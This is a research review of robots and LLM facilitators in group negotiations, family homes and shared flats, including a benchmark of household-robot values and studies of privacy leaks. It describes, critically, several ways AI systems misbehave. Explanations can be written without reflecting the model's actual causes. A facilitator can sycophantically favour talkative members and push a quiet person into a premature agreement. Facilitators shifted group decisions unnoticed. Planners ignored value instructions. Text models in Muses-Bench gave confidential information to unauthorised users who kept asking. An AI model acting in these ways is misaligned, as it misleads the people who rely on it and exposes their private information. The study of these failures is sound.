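Spitale and colleagues avoid calling the explanations "reasoning", because they claim no access to how the model makes its decisions. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes the robot's next remark, by producing words that fit the text so far. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against what led the model to its choice.

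Suppose the orchestrator has a robot propose that Ben take the smallest room, and explains that the group is close to agreement and Ben hasn't objected. The model could write this explanation even if it chose the proposal because Ana spoke last or spoke for longer. Christian and Mazor's tests give a reason to doubt such explanations, since the models tested were poor at estimating what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender.

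An explanation can influence the model's decision only if the model writes it first. Even then, the model might have made the same decision after writing a different explanation.

A researcher could test an explanation by rerunning the conversation from the same point with one change. If the stated reason is that Ben hasn't objected, the researcher can add an objection and see whether the robot still makes the proposal. Swapping the order in which Ana and Ben spoke would test a possible cause that the explanation leaves out. Spitale and colleagues ran neither test, so their counts cover only the reasons the model wrote down.

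Those reasons are still useful because some contain claims that anyone can check. If the system explains a decision by saying that everybody has agreed, but the transcript shows that Ben said he would rather not, the system has missed or ignored him, whatever caused its decision. Spitale and colleagues also conclude that the system effectively addressed key challenges of the negotiation. The explanations can't establish this because they were not compared with what happened in the groups, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

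### A wish that someone mentions once

Imagine that Ana, Ben and a third flatmate, Cleo, are dividing the rooms. Ben works nights and sleeps during the day. He says, "I'd sort of prefer not to be on the street side", without saying why. Ana and Cleo discuss prices for several minutes. Then the mover says, "So Ana takes the large room for 800 francs, Cleo the quiet one for 650, and Ben the one on the street for 550. Shall we go with that?"

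Before this remark, Ben only had to say what he wanted, but now he has to reject a plan that two people like and that the robot has presented as nearly settled. If he says nothing, the group has agreed, and a study that counted agreements would record a success. The model could make this worse through sycophancy if it treated the most talkative flatmate as its user.

Ben's problem is that nobody knows his reason, and the robot might solve it with a single question. If he had explained about his night shifts and the others had still outvoted him, his problem would be a lack of bargaining power, and a question wouldn't help. His claim could also be weaker than theirs. If he has no particular need for quiet and Cleo does, he ought to lose, and a robot that always helped the losing side would be unfair to Cleo.

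A suggestion can also sound like a compromise when one person loses. In the kitchen, a mover might suggest putting Ben's papers on the shelf. Ana then gets the bare table she asked for, while Ben, who wanted his papers left where they were, gets nothing except that they aren't damaged.

All of this is conjecture when applied to the robots. In the data, the orchestrator wrote mostly about agreement and often had a robot propose a final solution. Spitale and colleagues go beyond the data in suggesting that such interventions may limit deeper deliberation. They don't report who got which room, whether quieter students gave way, or whether groups with an opposer agreed less often.

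Closer evidence comes from text chats in which groups had an LLM facilitator and no robot. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people, who discussed in groups of three how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. The larger of its experiments compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed inclusive, although they contributed to the discussion about as unequally as they did without one. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator influenced the outcome. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, and a shift towards one charity is not the same as a loss for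 one person, but the study does show that a group can be happy with a facilitator that has changed its decision.

### The case for a facilitating robot

Ben may not be better off without the robot. Ana and Cleo may settle the rooms between them without asking why he dislikes the street side. Groups often fail in this way, spending their time on what everybody already knows and agreeing too early on a favourite.

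Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a facilitator helps. In a text chat, 138 groups of three chose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's share pointed to a different candidate. A group could find the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

After new messages arrived, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote the message for that intervention. It did not know which candidate was best. The correct candidate was chosen by 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator, 26 of 46 with one that wrote to each member privately, and 26 of 46 with one that addressed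 the whole group.

That is a large improvement, from 33% to 57%. Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average against 1.7. Ben's night shifts are a similar private fact, so a robot that asked about them could lead to a better decision about the rooms. However, all three people in the experiment wanted the same thing, since they earned a bonus if they unanimously picked the best candidate. Cleo may still want the quiet room after she learns about Ben's night shifts.

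The benefit also isn't reliable. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. With a GPT-4o facilitator, the least active members engaged more and groups shared more information, but their final decisions showed no statistically significant improvement. Human facilitators made no significant difference to the decisions either.

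The devil's advocate in Córdova and colleagues' chat did a similar job to the opposer in the flat-sharing game, but at different times. The devil's advocate's score rose when people agreed quickly without looking at alternatives, whereas when the orchestrator in the flat-sharing game wrote about agreement, it chose the opposer for only 9 of 94 remarks.

### A rule that counts seconds

A designer who doesn't want a language model to decide whom the robot addresses can use a fixed rule. Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Moderating Group Conversation Dynamics with Social Robots*, programmed a Pepper robot to speak to whoever had said the least. They calculated each person's share of the conversation over the last few minutes:

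$$D_i = 0.5\,T_i + 0.5\,W_i$$

Person $i$'s score is the average of $T_i$, their share of the speaking time, and $W_i$, their share of the words, so anyone can check why the robot chose a particular person. If Ana has had 50% of the time and 60% of the words, her score is 0.55. If Ben has had 10% of the time and 6% of the words, his score is 0.08, so the robot asks him the next question.

In the hard version of the rule, if Ana answered a question meant for Ben, the robot ignored her and asked him again. In the soft version, it replied to her and then went back to Ben. Under a separate policy, the robot tracked who tended to speak after whom to find subgroups, and addressed someone outside the current subgroup.

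Grassi and colleagues tried these policies with 300 pupils at a middle school in Genoa, in 75 groups of four. Each group talked with Pepper for 15 minutes, with 15 groups per policy. The robot recognised voices and chose its sentences from a hand-built store of topics, without an LLM.

| Policy | Gap in speaking time (seconds) | Gap in words | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to steer | 40 | 66 | 3.0 |
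| Balancing, hard | 8 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Balancing, soft | 7 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Subgroups, hard | 19 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Subgroups, soft | 20 | 33 | 2.1 |

Each gap is the average difference between the most and least talkative pupils. Balancing cut the gap in speaking time by about 80%. The soft version did as well as the hard one, so ignoring the child who answered and pressing the quiet one a second time did not narrow the gap further.

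This is much stronger evidence than the orchestrator's explanations, because the team measured what the pupils did. But the team measured the same quantity that the rule controls. The study doesn't show whether quiet pupils wanted to talk or whether anyone paid attention to what they said. If Pepper gave Ben as much speaking time as Ana, he might talk about the weather and still end up in the room on the street. The pupils were also chatting and had nothing to divide up. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) suggests by its title that a robot may still be able to help when one member of a group has authority over the others.

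### HiBRIDGE and its small network

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) replaced the orchestrator with small neural networks trained on recorded conversations. One network decides whether the robot speaks. If it does, a second picks one of ten actions, each combining a kind of remark (question, statement, acknowledgement, follow-up or answer) with an addressee (one person or the whole group). Two of the researchers had also worked on the flat-sharing study.

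For each of the last six turns, the networks receive who spoke, to whom, for how long, after how much silence, and what kind of remark it was. They also receive running totals of how long each person has spoken to each of the others. They don't receive the words, so HiBRIDGE can detect that Ben has been quiet for a while but not that he wants his papers left alone.

The second network is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) rather than the single value an ordinary network learns. It averages the resulting predictions, which makes it less likely to learn chance patterns from a small dataset. The three datasets, from a shopping mall, the Paris memory clinic and the flat-sharing game, had only about 30 conversations each. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each system's first choice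 matched what the recorded robot had done.

| System | Shopping mall | Memory clinic | Shared flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3 | 18.8 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 20.5 | 30.6 | 12.1 |
| An earlier trained network | 47.8 | 57.8 | 49.1 |
| HiBRIDGE, ordinary network | 54.9 | 74.1 | 59.9 |
| HiBRIDGE, Bayesian network | 64.0 | 80.2 | 67.8 |

The Bayesian network did clearly better than the ordinary one, but the scores measure how closely a model imitates the robot's choices, not how good its own choices are. Several actions may be reasonable at the same moment, and only the one the robot took counts as correct. HiBRIDGE was trained on most of each dataset, while the language models were given three examples. In the flat-sharing data, the language-model orchestrator chose the robot's actions, so a network that imitates them well has learned the orchestrator's habits, which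 may include pushing for agreement.

The robot also relies heavily on a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The model labels whom each person was addressing and what kind of remark they made, and the networks depend on these labels. When the network chooses to address an individual, the model picks which one. It also writes the robot's words, including any that favour Ana or Ben when the two want different things.

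To try it live, Nigro and colleagues had six pairs of people, all students or researchers, imagine that they were in a shopping mall and talk with a Misty II robot for about three minutes. Each pair met two versions. The flat version picks one of the ten actions directly, and the hierarchical version chooses the addressee first and then the kind of remark. These are the average ratings out of 5:

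| | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Appropriate behaviour | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Contribution to the conversation | 3.83 | 3.58 |
| Managing the conversation | 3.25 | 2.92 |
| Balancing participation | 2.83 | 2.42 |
| Inclusivity | 2.75 | 2.50 |

With 12 participants, none of the differences between the versions was significant. Balance and inclusivity, the qualities a quiet person would most need, got the lowest ratings, below the midpoint of the scale. The study had no version in which a language model made all the decisions, so it can't show whether the networks did better than an orchestrator.

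HiBRIDGE also produces explanations, but in a different way. The team trained decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the network's choices, and GPT-5.4 then put the tests into sentences. These explanations describe an approximation of the network, but they have a firmer basis than the orchestrator's because a researcher can measure how often the tree and the network agree. When 20 people online compared explanations of the same robot behaviour, they chose the hierarchical version's in 45 of 80 cases and the flat version's in 23. Neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do next.

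### A text facilitator that learned to say less

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) described a facilitator that wrote its own rules. It works only in text chats, so it doesn't have to recognise voices or decide where to look. The team first recorded 432 conversations by 144 groups of three, each led by a language model with instructions that the researchers had written. Each group had an open discussion about a policy, a negotiation over money and a choice of charity.

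GUIDE started with an empty list of rules. One model read batches of the conversations, with the participants' ratings and comments, and drew lessons from them. Another turned the lessons into changes to the list. A third made a blind comparison of what the facilitator would do under the new and previous lists. The team had adjusted this third model until it agreed fairly well with human raters (a kappa of 0.70). GUIDE dropped rules that kept leading to poor choices, and the final list had 53 rules.

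Many of them are about holding back. The facilitator stays silent when people are talking quickly or have just asked each other a question, and it doesn't reopen an agreement the group has reached. It invites quieter members by name and prefers to ask a question rather than suggest numbers, because numbers could anchor the group's decision. In the flat-sharing game, by contrast, proposing a final solution was the orchestrator's most common reason.

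On 736 moments from conversations not used to train GUIDE, the judge preferred GUIDE's action to the one produced by the hand-written instructions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The team then tried GUIDE with 154 new groups in 462 conversations.

| | Hand-written instructions | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 |
| Friction and anger (out of 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
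| Comfort in speaking up (out of 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Groups that agreed on a deal | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Groups with a valid division of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |

Friction fell significantly, with 24.7% fewer messages. All three outcomes were worse, though not significantly, and the drop of nearly 8 points in valid divisions is large enough to matter if it is real. Liu and colleagues ran the two sets of conversations as separate studies and did not assign groups to them at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the results. They also had no group without a facilitator. The judge assessed one moment at a time, so it could score silence well at every turn without detecting that the facilitator had become less useful overall. Participants rated GUIDE's contribution to productivity lower than the hand-written version's,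 but they had also expected less from an AI facilitator beforehand.

The negotiation comes closest to Ben's position, because its three players had unequal power. Players A and B could share $9 without C, A and C could share $7, and B and C could share $5. All three together could share $10. Including C adds only $1, so if C asks for $2, A and B do better without C. A deal between A and B that leaves C with nothing counts as a success in the table, and the main results don't include how much the players in C's position received.

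## 2026: Family homes, competing values and private information

A household robot often has to choose between people's interests before anyone has made a request. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses a benchmark called RobotValues to test how planners, the models that pick a robot's next action, make these choices. In the opening example, there is water on a hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before somebody slips or comfort the woman first.

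### Building 8,707 scenarios

RobotValues contains 8,707 scenarios with 59,612 possible actions, or about seven per scenario. Filming real households would have raised privacy problems and produced too few examples, so Han and colleagues had models generate the data in five steps:

1. They drew a person from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and added a room and a time of day. One such person is a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who works part-time and lives with a parent-in-law.
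2. A language model wrote a scene around this person, with the robot's task, the moment of decision and the people whom the decision affects.
3. A model wrote 17 possible actions, each meant to put a different value first, such as privacy, efficiency, dignity or obedience to the owner.
4. A model wrote each affected person's reaction to each action and marked it as support, opposition, mixed or neutral. From these reactions, a model then named the value that the action served.
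5. An image model drew the scene as the robot's camera would see it, and GPT-5-mini wrote a short text with the facts that the picture couldn't show.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked the results after each stage with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scene was realistic and whether a robot could carry out the action. It had given more than 85% of cases a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Of 16,000 initial scenarios, 10,073 passed the automatic checks. One of the researchers then looked at every remaining image and removed 1,366, mostly for faults such as malformed bodies and impossible objects. This took about 30 hours, or 11 seconds per image, which is enough time to spot visual faults but not to judge whether a family's situation makes sense.

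Two of the researchers also labelled about 100 samples for each type of check. The automatic judge agreed well with them on most single questions, with average $F_1$ scores between 0.88 and 0.98. It agreed less well on the overall decision to keep or reject a scenario, where the score was 0.68.

### How many scenarios set people against each other

Han and colleagues asked the model for scenes in which reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot should do. The people in the scene don't have to disagree. For example, the woman in the hallway isn't in conflict with anyone, but the robot can't do two good things at once.

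The dataset's statistics include the number of people visible in each image but not the number of disagreements. One person is visible in 60.9% of the images, two in 31.4%, three or more in 5.7% and nobody in 2.0%. About 3,230 scenarios therefore show at least two people, but this is a poor guide to the number of conflicts, because two people in a kitchen may want the same thing and a person who objects may be in another room. The reactions from the fourth step would give a better count, since an action that one resident supports and another opposes suggests a disagreement.

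In one published scenario, a planner has to choose what a robot does while clearing a storage area for a new shelving unit. The robot has just brought in an empty bin for things to donate or throw away, and a woman has stopped to look through a box of personal mementos. She owns the things, and nobody else is involved.

To turn this into a disagreement, suppose Ana has ordered the shelves, which arrive this afternoon, and Ben is looking through the box. The actions and reactions below are invented, but the values come from the benchmark's list of ten norms for household robots.

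| Possible action | Value it serves | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the other boxes around Ben | Efficiency | Supports | Mixed |
| Tell Ben that Ana wants the room empty by three | Command | Supports | Opposes |
| Leave and come back in an hour | Accommodation | Opposes | Supports |
| Offer to carry the open box to the sofa | Consideration | Supports | Mixed |
| Wait outside so as not to see the mementos | Privacy | Opposes | Supports |

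The planner sees the picture, the context and the possible actions, and picks an action. If it leaves and comes back, the benchmark records a preference for accommodation, or fitting in with what people are doing. This preference helps Ben only because he has the box. If Ana were looking through the mementos and Ben were waiting for the shelves, it would help Ana. A model's score on values therefore doesn't show whose side it would take in an argument.

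Two of the norms depend on an owner. "Command" means following the owner's commands, and "loyalty" means maximising the owner's interests. In a flat with two owners, neither definition settles which owner the robot should follow.

### Which values the models favoured

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Robotics researchers use all ten, and most are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The team left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was too slow and expensive to run on the full set. The results may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

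In the first test, each model chose the action it considered most appropriate. It did this five times per scenario, with the actions in a different order each time to reduce the effect of position. The team then treated each choice as a series of contests that the chosen action's value had won against the values of the other actions, and fitted a strength $w$ to each value:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

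$P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that the model prefers an action serving value $i$ to one serving value $j$. If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, the model would choose the safe action over the private one three times out of four.

The models consistently gave high priority to safety and accommodation and low priority to privacy and the protection of sensitive information. They would therefore tend to mop the floor and work around people's routines, but would be less likely to wait outside while Ben looks through his box.

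The second test matters more to a family that wants its own rules. In this test, the prompt told the model which value to put first, and the team checked whether the model chose an action that served that value. The table separates cases where the model's usual choice already reflected the requested value from cases where it didn't.

| Model | Requested value matched the usual choice (%) | Requested value differed (%) |
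|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8 | 18.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8 | 13.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7 | 17.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3 | 19.6 |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9 | 20.4 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1 | 19.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3 | 16.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7 | 24.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3 | 20.7 |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9 | 21.9 |
| Choosing at random | about 35 | about 20 |

When the instruction went against a model's habit, the models did about as well on average as random choice. The team also asked the models which action served which value. Even when a model answered correctly, it followed the instruction in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases, so failing to recognize the values doesn't fully explain the result. If a family wrote "Ben's things are private" into the prompt of such a model, the rule might change its behavior very little.

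After the team trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenarios, its accuracy in unseen conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. The unseen scenarios came from the same generator as the training ones, so the result doesn't establish that the model would follow an instruction in a real home. It also doesn't settle who in the family gives the instruction.

### Reminders in eight homes

In two trials with real families, mostly parents decided the robot's priorities. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) planned reminders with ten families, each with a child between 7 and 14. They then gave eight of the families a Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, for four days.

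A scheduling program followed each family's plan to decide where the robot should be. Once there, the robot took a picture, and a small program on the team's own computer checked it for people and objects. If the program found anything relevant, the software sent the picture to GPT-4.1, which judged whether the condition for a reminder was met, such as two children doing homework together. GPT-4.1-mini handled conversations, and its input included some past conversations and the family members' reminders.

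The robots gave 77 reminders, between 2 and 25 per family. They gave 49 without being asked, and family members looked up the other 28 on the screen. In one home the robot never left its charging dock, and in others the battery ran out without anyone noticing.

Most reminders were for children. One family's plan had the robot tell the son to brush his teeth, ask the two children whether they wanted to do their homework separately, and ask the parents whether they had rewarded the children for good behaviour. Parents in seven of the eight families liked handing reminders over to something they saw as neutral. One mother said the robot didn't lose its temper. But the robot wasn't neutral, because the plan it followed contained the parents' rules.

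In one home, the robot directly backed a mother who was arguing with her son. She was making dinner, and he wanted to play with his toys instead of helping. When the robot came over with a reminder, she asked it, half joking, whether it had anything to say about family cooperation. It gave a short speech on why cooperation is important. The mother appreciated this, but Xu and colleagues don't report what her son thought.

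The mother asked for a speech about cooperation, so the speech isn't good evidence that the model preferred her side. If her son had asked whether the robot had anything to say about children needing time to play, it might have given him a speech too. Either way, the robot supports whoever thinks to ask, and in an argument between an adult and a child that will often be the adult.

Some of the children were unimpressed by the robot. One told it to shut up when it announced bedtime. Another spent most of his time upstairs with his iPad instead of in the living room, possibly to avoid the reminders about screen time. A third said the robot wouldn't hit him, "unless it tells my parents." Xu and colleagues suggest involving the parents to make the reminders more effective, but they warn that this could change the roles of parent and robot and raises questions about sharing information within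 a family. If a robot reports a child who stays up late, it gives the parents' rules more force but also gives the child a reason to keep things from it.

### A father, a daughter and the homework

In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) left a small robot, Misty II, for about a week with each of ten families who had a child aged 9 to 12. The robot went through a checklist with the child in the morning, talked about the school day in the afternoon, and helped the family plan the next day. A commercial language model produced the robot's side of the conversations. Parents entered the family's schedule and their own questions for the child into a shared spreadsheet, which the software passed to the robot. Every night, a researcher read the conversations to check that the children were safe and updated the spreadsheet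 where plans had changed.

Before the trial week, the families tried out a prototype. During one of these visits, a father asked whether he could switch off the robot's answers while his daughter was doing her homework, and she begged him not to. The robot replied that it understood his concern but couldn't turn off its ability to answer questions. It suggested that he encourage her to try the homework first and ask for help only if she really needed it. The daughter sighed and asked, "Why do you have to say that?" She added that she could still ask Google.

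The robot's apparent compromise let the daughter keep what she wanted, a robot that answers homework questions. The robot agreed with the father's principle but left him to enforce it. The daughter's sigh suggests that she still heard the robot as taking his side. The matter was settled when the robot said it couldn't switch the answers off. It may have had no way to do so during the conversation, but the researchers could have instructed the model not to answer homework questions.

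The exchange is the closest either trial came to Ana and Ben's table, and it doesn't support a last-speaker effect, since the daughter spoke last and the robot spoke to her father. But it is a single exchange, and the robot may not have heard her. In the finished system, people had to press and hold a bumper on the robot while they spoke. If the prototype worked the same way and only the father was pressing, the model had only one request to answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that families may need settings for how much help the robot gives, but family members would still have to resolve their disagreement when choosing the settings.

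Other conflicts were over the robot itself. Siblings in four families sometimes fought over it and had to take turns. A mother in another family occasionally turned it off because its reminders for other family members distracted her. These conflicts did not involve the language model.

### What children told the robot

Nine of the ten families in the school trial felt that the robot, Misty, helped with their main difficulties in keeping up with school, partly because parents learned things their children hadn't told them. One father found he could learn what was happening at school by sitting nearby while his child talked to Misty. Another told his daughter that she rarely spoke to him about schoolwork but had told the robot how she did on a test.

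The designers intended this. They expected parents to be in the room and let them choose some of the robot's questions, such as whether anything at school had been frustrating. A child may still forget that a parent is there. One girl told Misty that it was her new best friend, like a sibling she could talk to. She might not have said the same things to her father, who could be listening, or to the researcher, who read the conversation that night.

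Here the parents learned what a child had said by overhearing it, without the robot having to remember or repeat anything. A robot that remembers what someone said can repeat it to others after that person has left the room.

### How a secret could get from one person to another

Suppose that Ben, alone with the robot on Monday, tells it that he is looking for a flat of his own and asks for a reminder about a viewing on Thursday. Ana doesn't know that he wants to move out. On Wednesday she asks the robot, "Is anything happening on Thursday?" There are several ways for her to find out:

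- The robot has one memory for the household. The software searches it for passages about Thursday, finds Ben's viewing, and puts it into the model's input. The model then gives Ana a correct and helpful answer.
- The robot keeps a separate memory for each person, as Nadine does, but mistakes Ana for Ben and searches his.
- The model's input contains Ben's plans and an instruction to keep them private, and the model gives way when Ana keeps asking, as several text models did in Muses-Bench.
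- The robot refuses in a way that gives the secret away, for example by saying that it can't discuss Ben's plans for Thursday.
- The robot keeps the secret from Ana all week and then reminds Ben aloud while she is in the room.

In the first case, every component works as designed. The software retrieves the most relevant passage and the model answers the question, but neither was given any indication that the viewing was a secret. Ben may not have said so, because to him it was obvious.

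Separate memories prevent this only if the robot recognises people correctly. If Ana asked ten questions a day and the face software had the lower of its two error rates in Ghent, 4.2%, the robot would search the wrong person's memory every two or three days. Most of those searches would turn up nothing private, but over a year some probably would.

A family can't solve the problem by resetting the robot between users, as the Paris hospital team did, because that would also erase the reminders.

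### Leaks that people feared

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 adults in the United States in March and April 2024. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot, and about half had never heard of social robots. The team described a robot with cameras, microphones and a personality, and led the participants to believe that a company was developing it. The interviews covered situations such as buying the robot for oneself, a child, an older relative or a shared household.

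About half of the participants worried that a shared robot would leak their data to its other users. One asked whether a roommate with bad intentions could get at sensitive information. The interviewers hadn't yet mentioned privacy or security, so they hadn't prompted the concern. Most participants had little or no concern about a robot they would buy for themselves, which suggests that many of them were worried about the other people in the home. But they were imagining a product they had never used, so while their fear mattered to how they would treat such a robot, it isn't evidence of how often one would leak data.

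In the next study, a robot did repeat what other people had supposedly told it. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort pipe fittings for about 17 minutes next to a robot arm, which sorted pipes and chatted with them using GPT-4o. For half of the participants, a second step rewrote some of the robot's remarks to mention experiences the researchers had invented for it, including conversations with other people. The researchers expected people to open up to a robot that shared more.

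Instead, participants who heard about the earlier conversations revealed significantly less about themselves, although they spoke roughly as much as the others. One said they stopped talking to the robot after realising it was "just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on." A participant who had the less forthcoming robot similarly worried that if they complained about their boss, the boss might get to read it.

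Privacy is only one possible explanation. Participants also found it odd or insincere for an industrial arm to talk about its past, and Pineda and colleagues can't separate this reaction from participants' fear of having their words repeated. The robot also never passed on anything a real person had said.

The evidence so far is therefore of very different kinds:

| Where | What happened | Observed or feared |
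|---|---|---|
| Reminder trial, Xu and colleagues | The robot took a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder | Observed, but nobody reported that the reminder was private |
| School trial, Xu and colleagues | Parents heard what their children told the robot | Observed, and intended |
| Muses-Bench | Text models gave confidential information to unauthorised users | Observed in text, with invented people and no robot |
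| Workplace study, Pineda and colleagues | A participant went quiet after the robot retold invented conversations | Feared |
| Interviews, Bell and colleagues | About half the participants expected a shared robot to leak to other users | Feared |

No robot in these cases remembered one person's secret and told it to someone else. The first row comes closest, and it has the same cause as the second route to Ben's secret. If the mother's reminder had been about a medical appointment, her daughter would have known about it before she did.

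The fear that a robot will repeat private information can do harm even if the robot never does. In the shared flat, Ben could get a quiet room by telling the robot that he works nights. If he expects the robot to repeat this, he may not mention it, and the robot will go on suggesting the room facing the street. This is a guess, but the workplace study gives some support for it, because people there kept talking but left out personal details.

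### Whose commands count

The two family trials handled this informally. Anyone could start a conversation with Temi by saying "Hey, Temi", and buttons on its screen opened the reminders, the family's messages to one another and a privacy mode. Xu and colleagues don't mention anyone having to identify themselves. Misty responded to whoever held its bumper, but the spreadsheet determined what it asked and when it gave reminders. The families could edit the spreadsheet throughout, and in practice the parents filled it in.

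Temi and Misty are commercial robots, but both teams wrote their own software for them, so the trials don't show how a manufacturer would deal with a family's competing requests. To prepare their interviews, Bell and colleagues searched Amazon in February 2024 and found five general-purpose home robots: EBO X, Astro, Eilik, Misa and Loona. They combined the advertised features into one description with six headings: visual recognition, voice recognition, expressive communication, personalisation, navigation and mapping, and an internet connection.

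The first two could help a robot tell Ana from Ben, and personalisation might include a profile for each. No heading covers whose command the robot follows when the two disagree, or whether one user can find out what another has said. This is weak evidence about the makers' rules, because the team was collecting features for an interview, not reading manuals, and the products may have changed since. It does suggest that makers find it easier to advertise a robot's ability to recognise people than a rule about which of them it obeys.

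Some participants wanted to control who could use the robot and see the data it had collected, so that a house guest couldn't. A few wanted to review and delete the data. For a robot that talks to children, participants wanted complete control over the data and preferred the robot to ask permission each time it used any. That would protect a child from the manufacturer, but it would also let a parent read what the child had told the robot in confidence. All the participants were adults deciding on the child's behalf.
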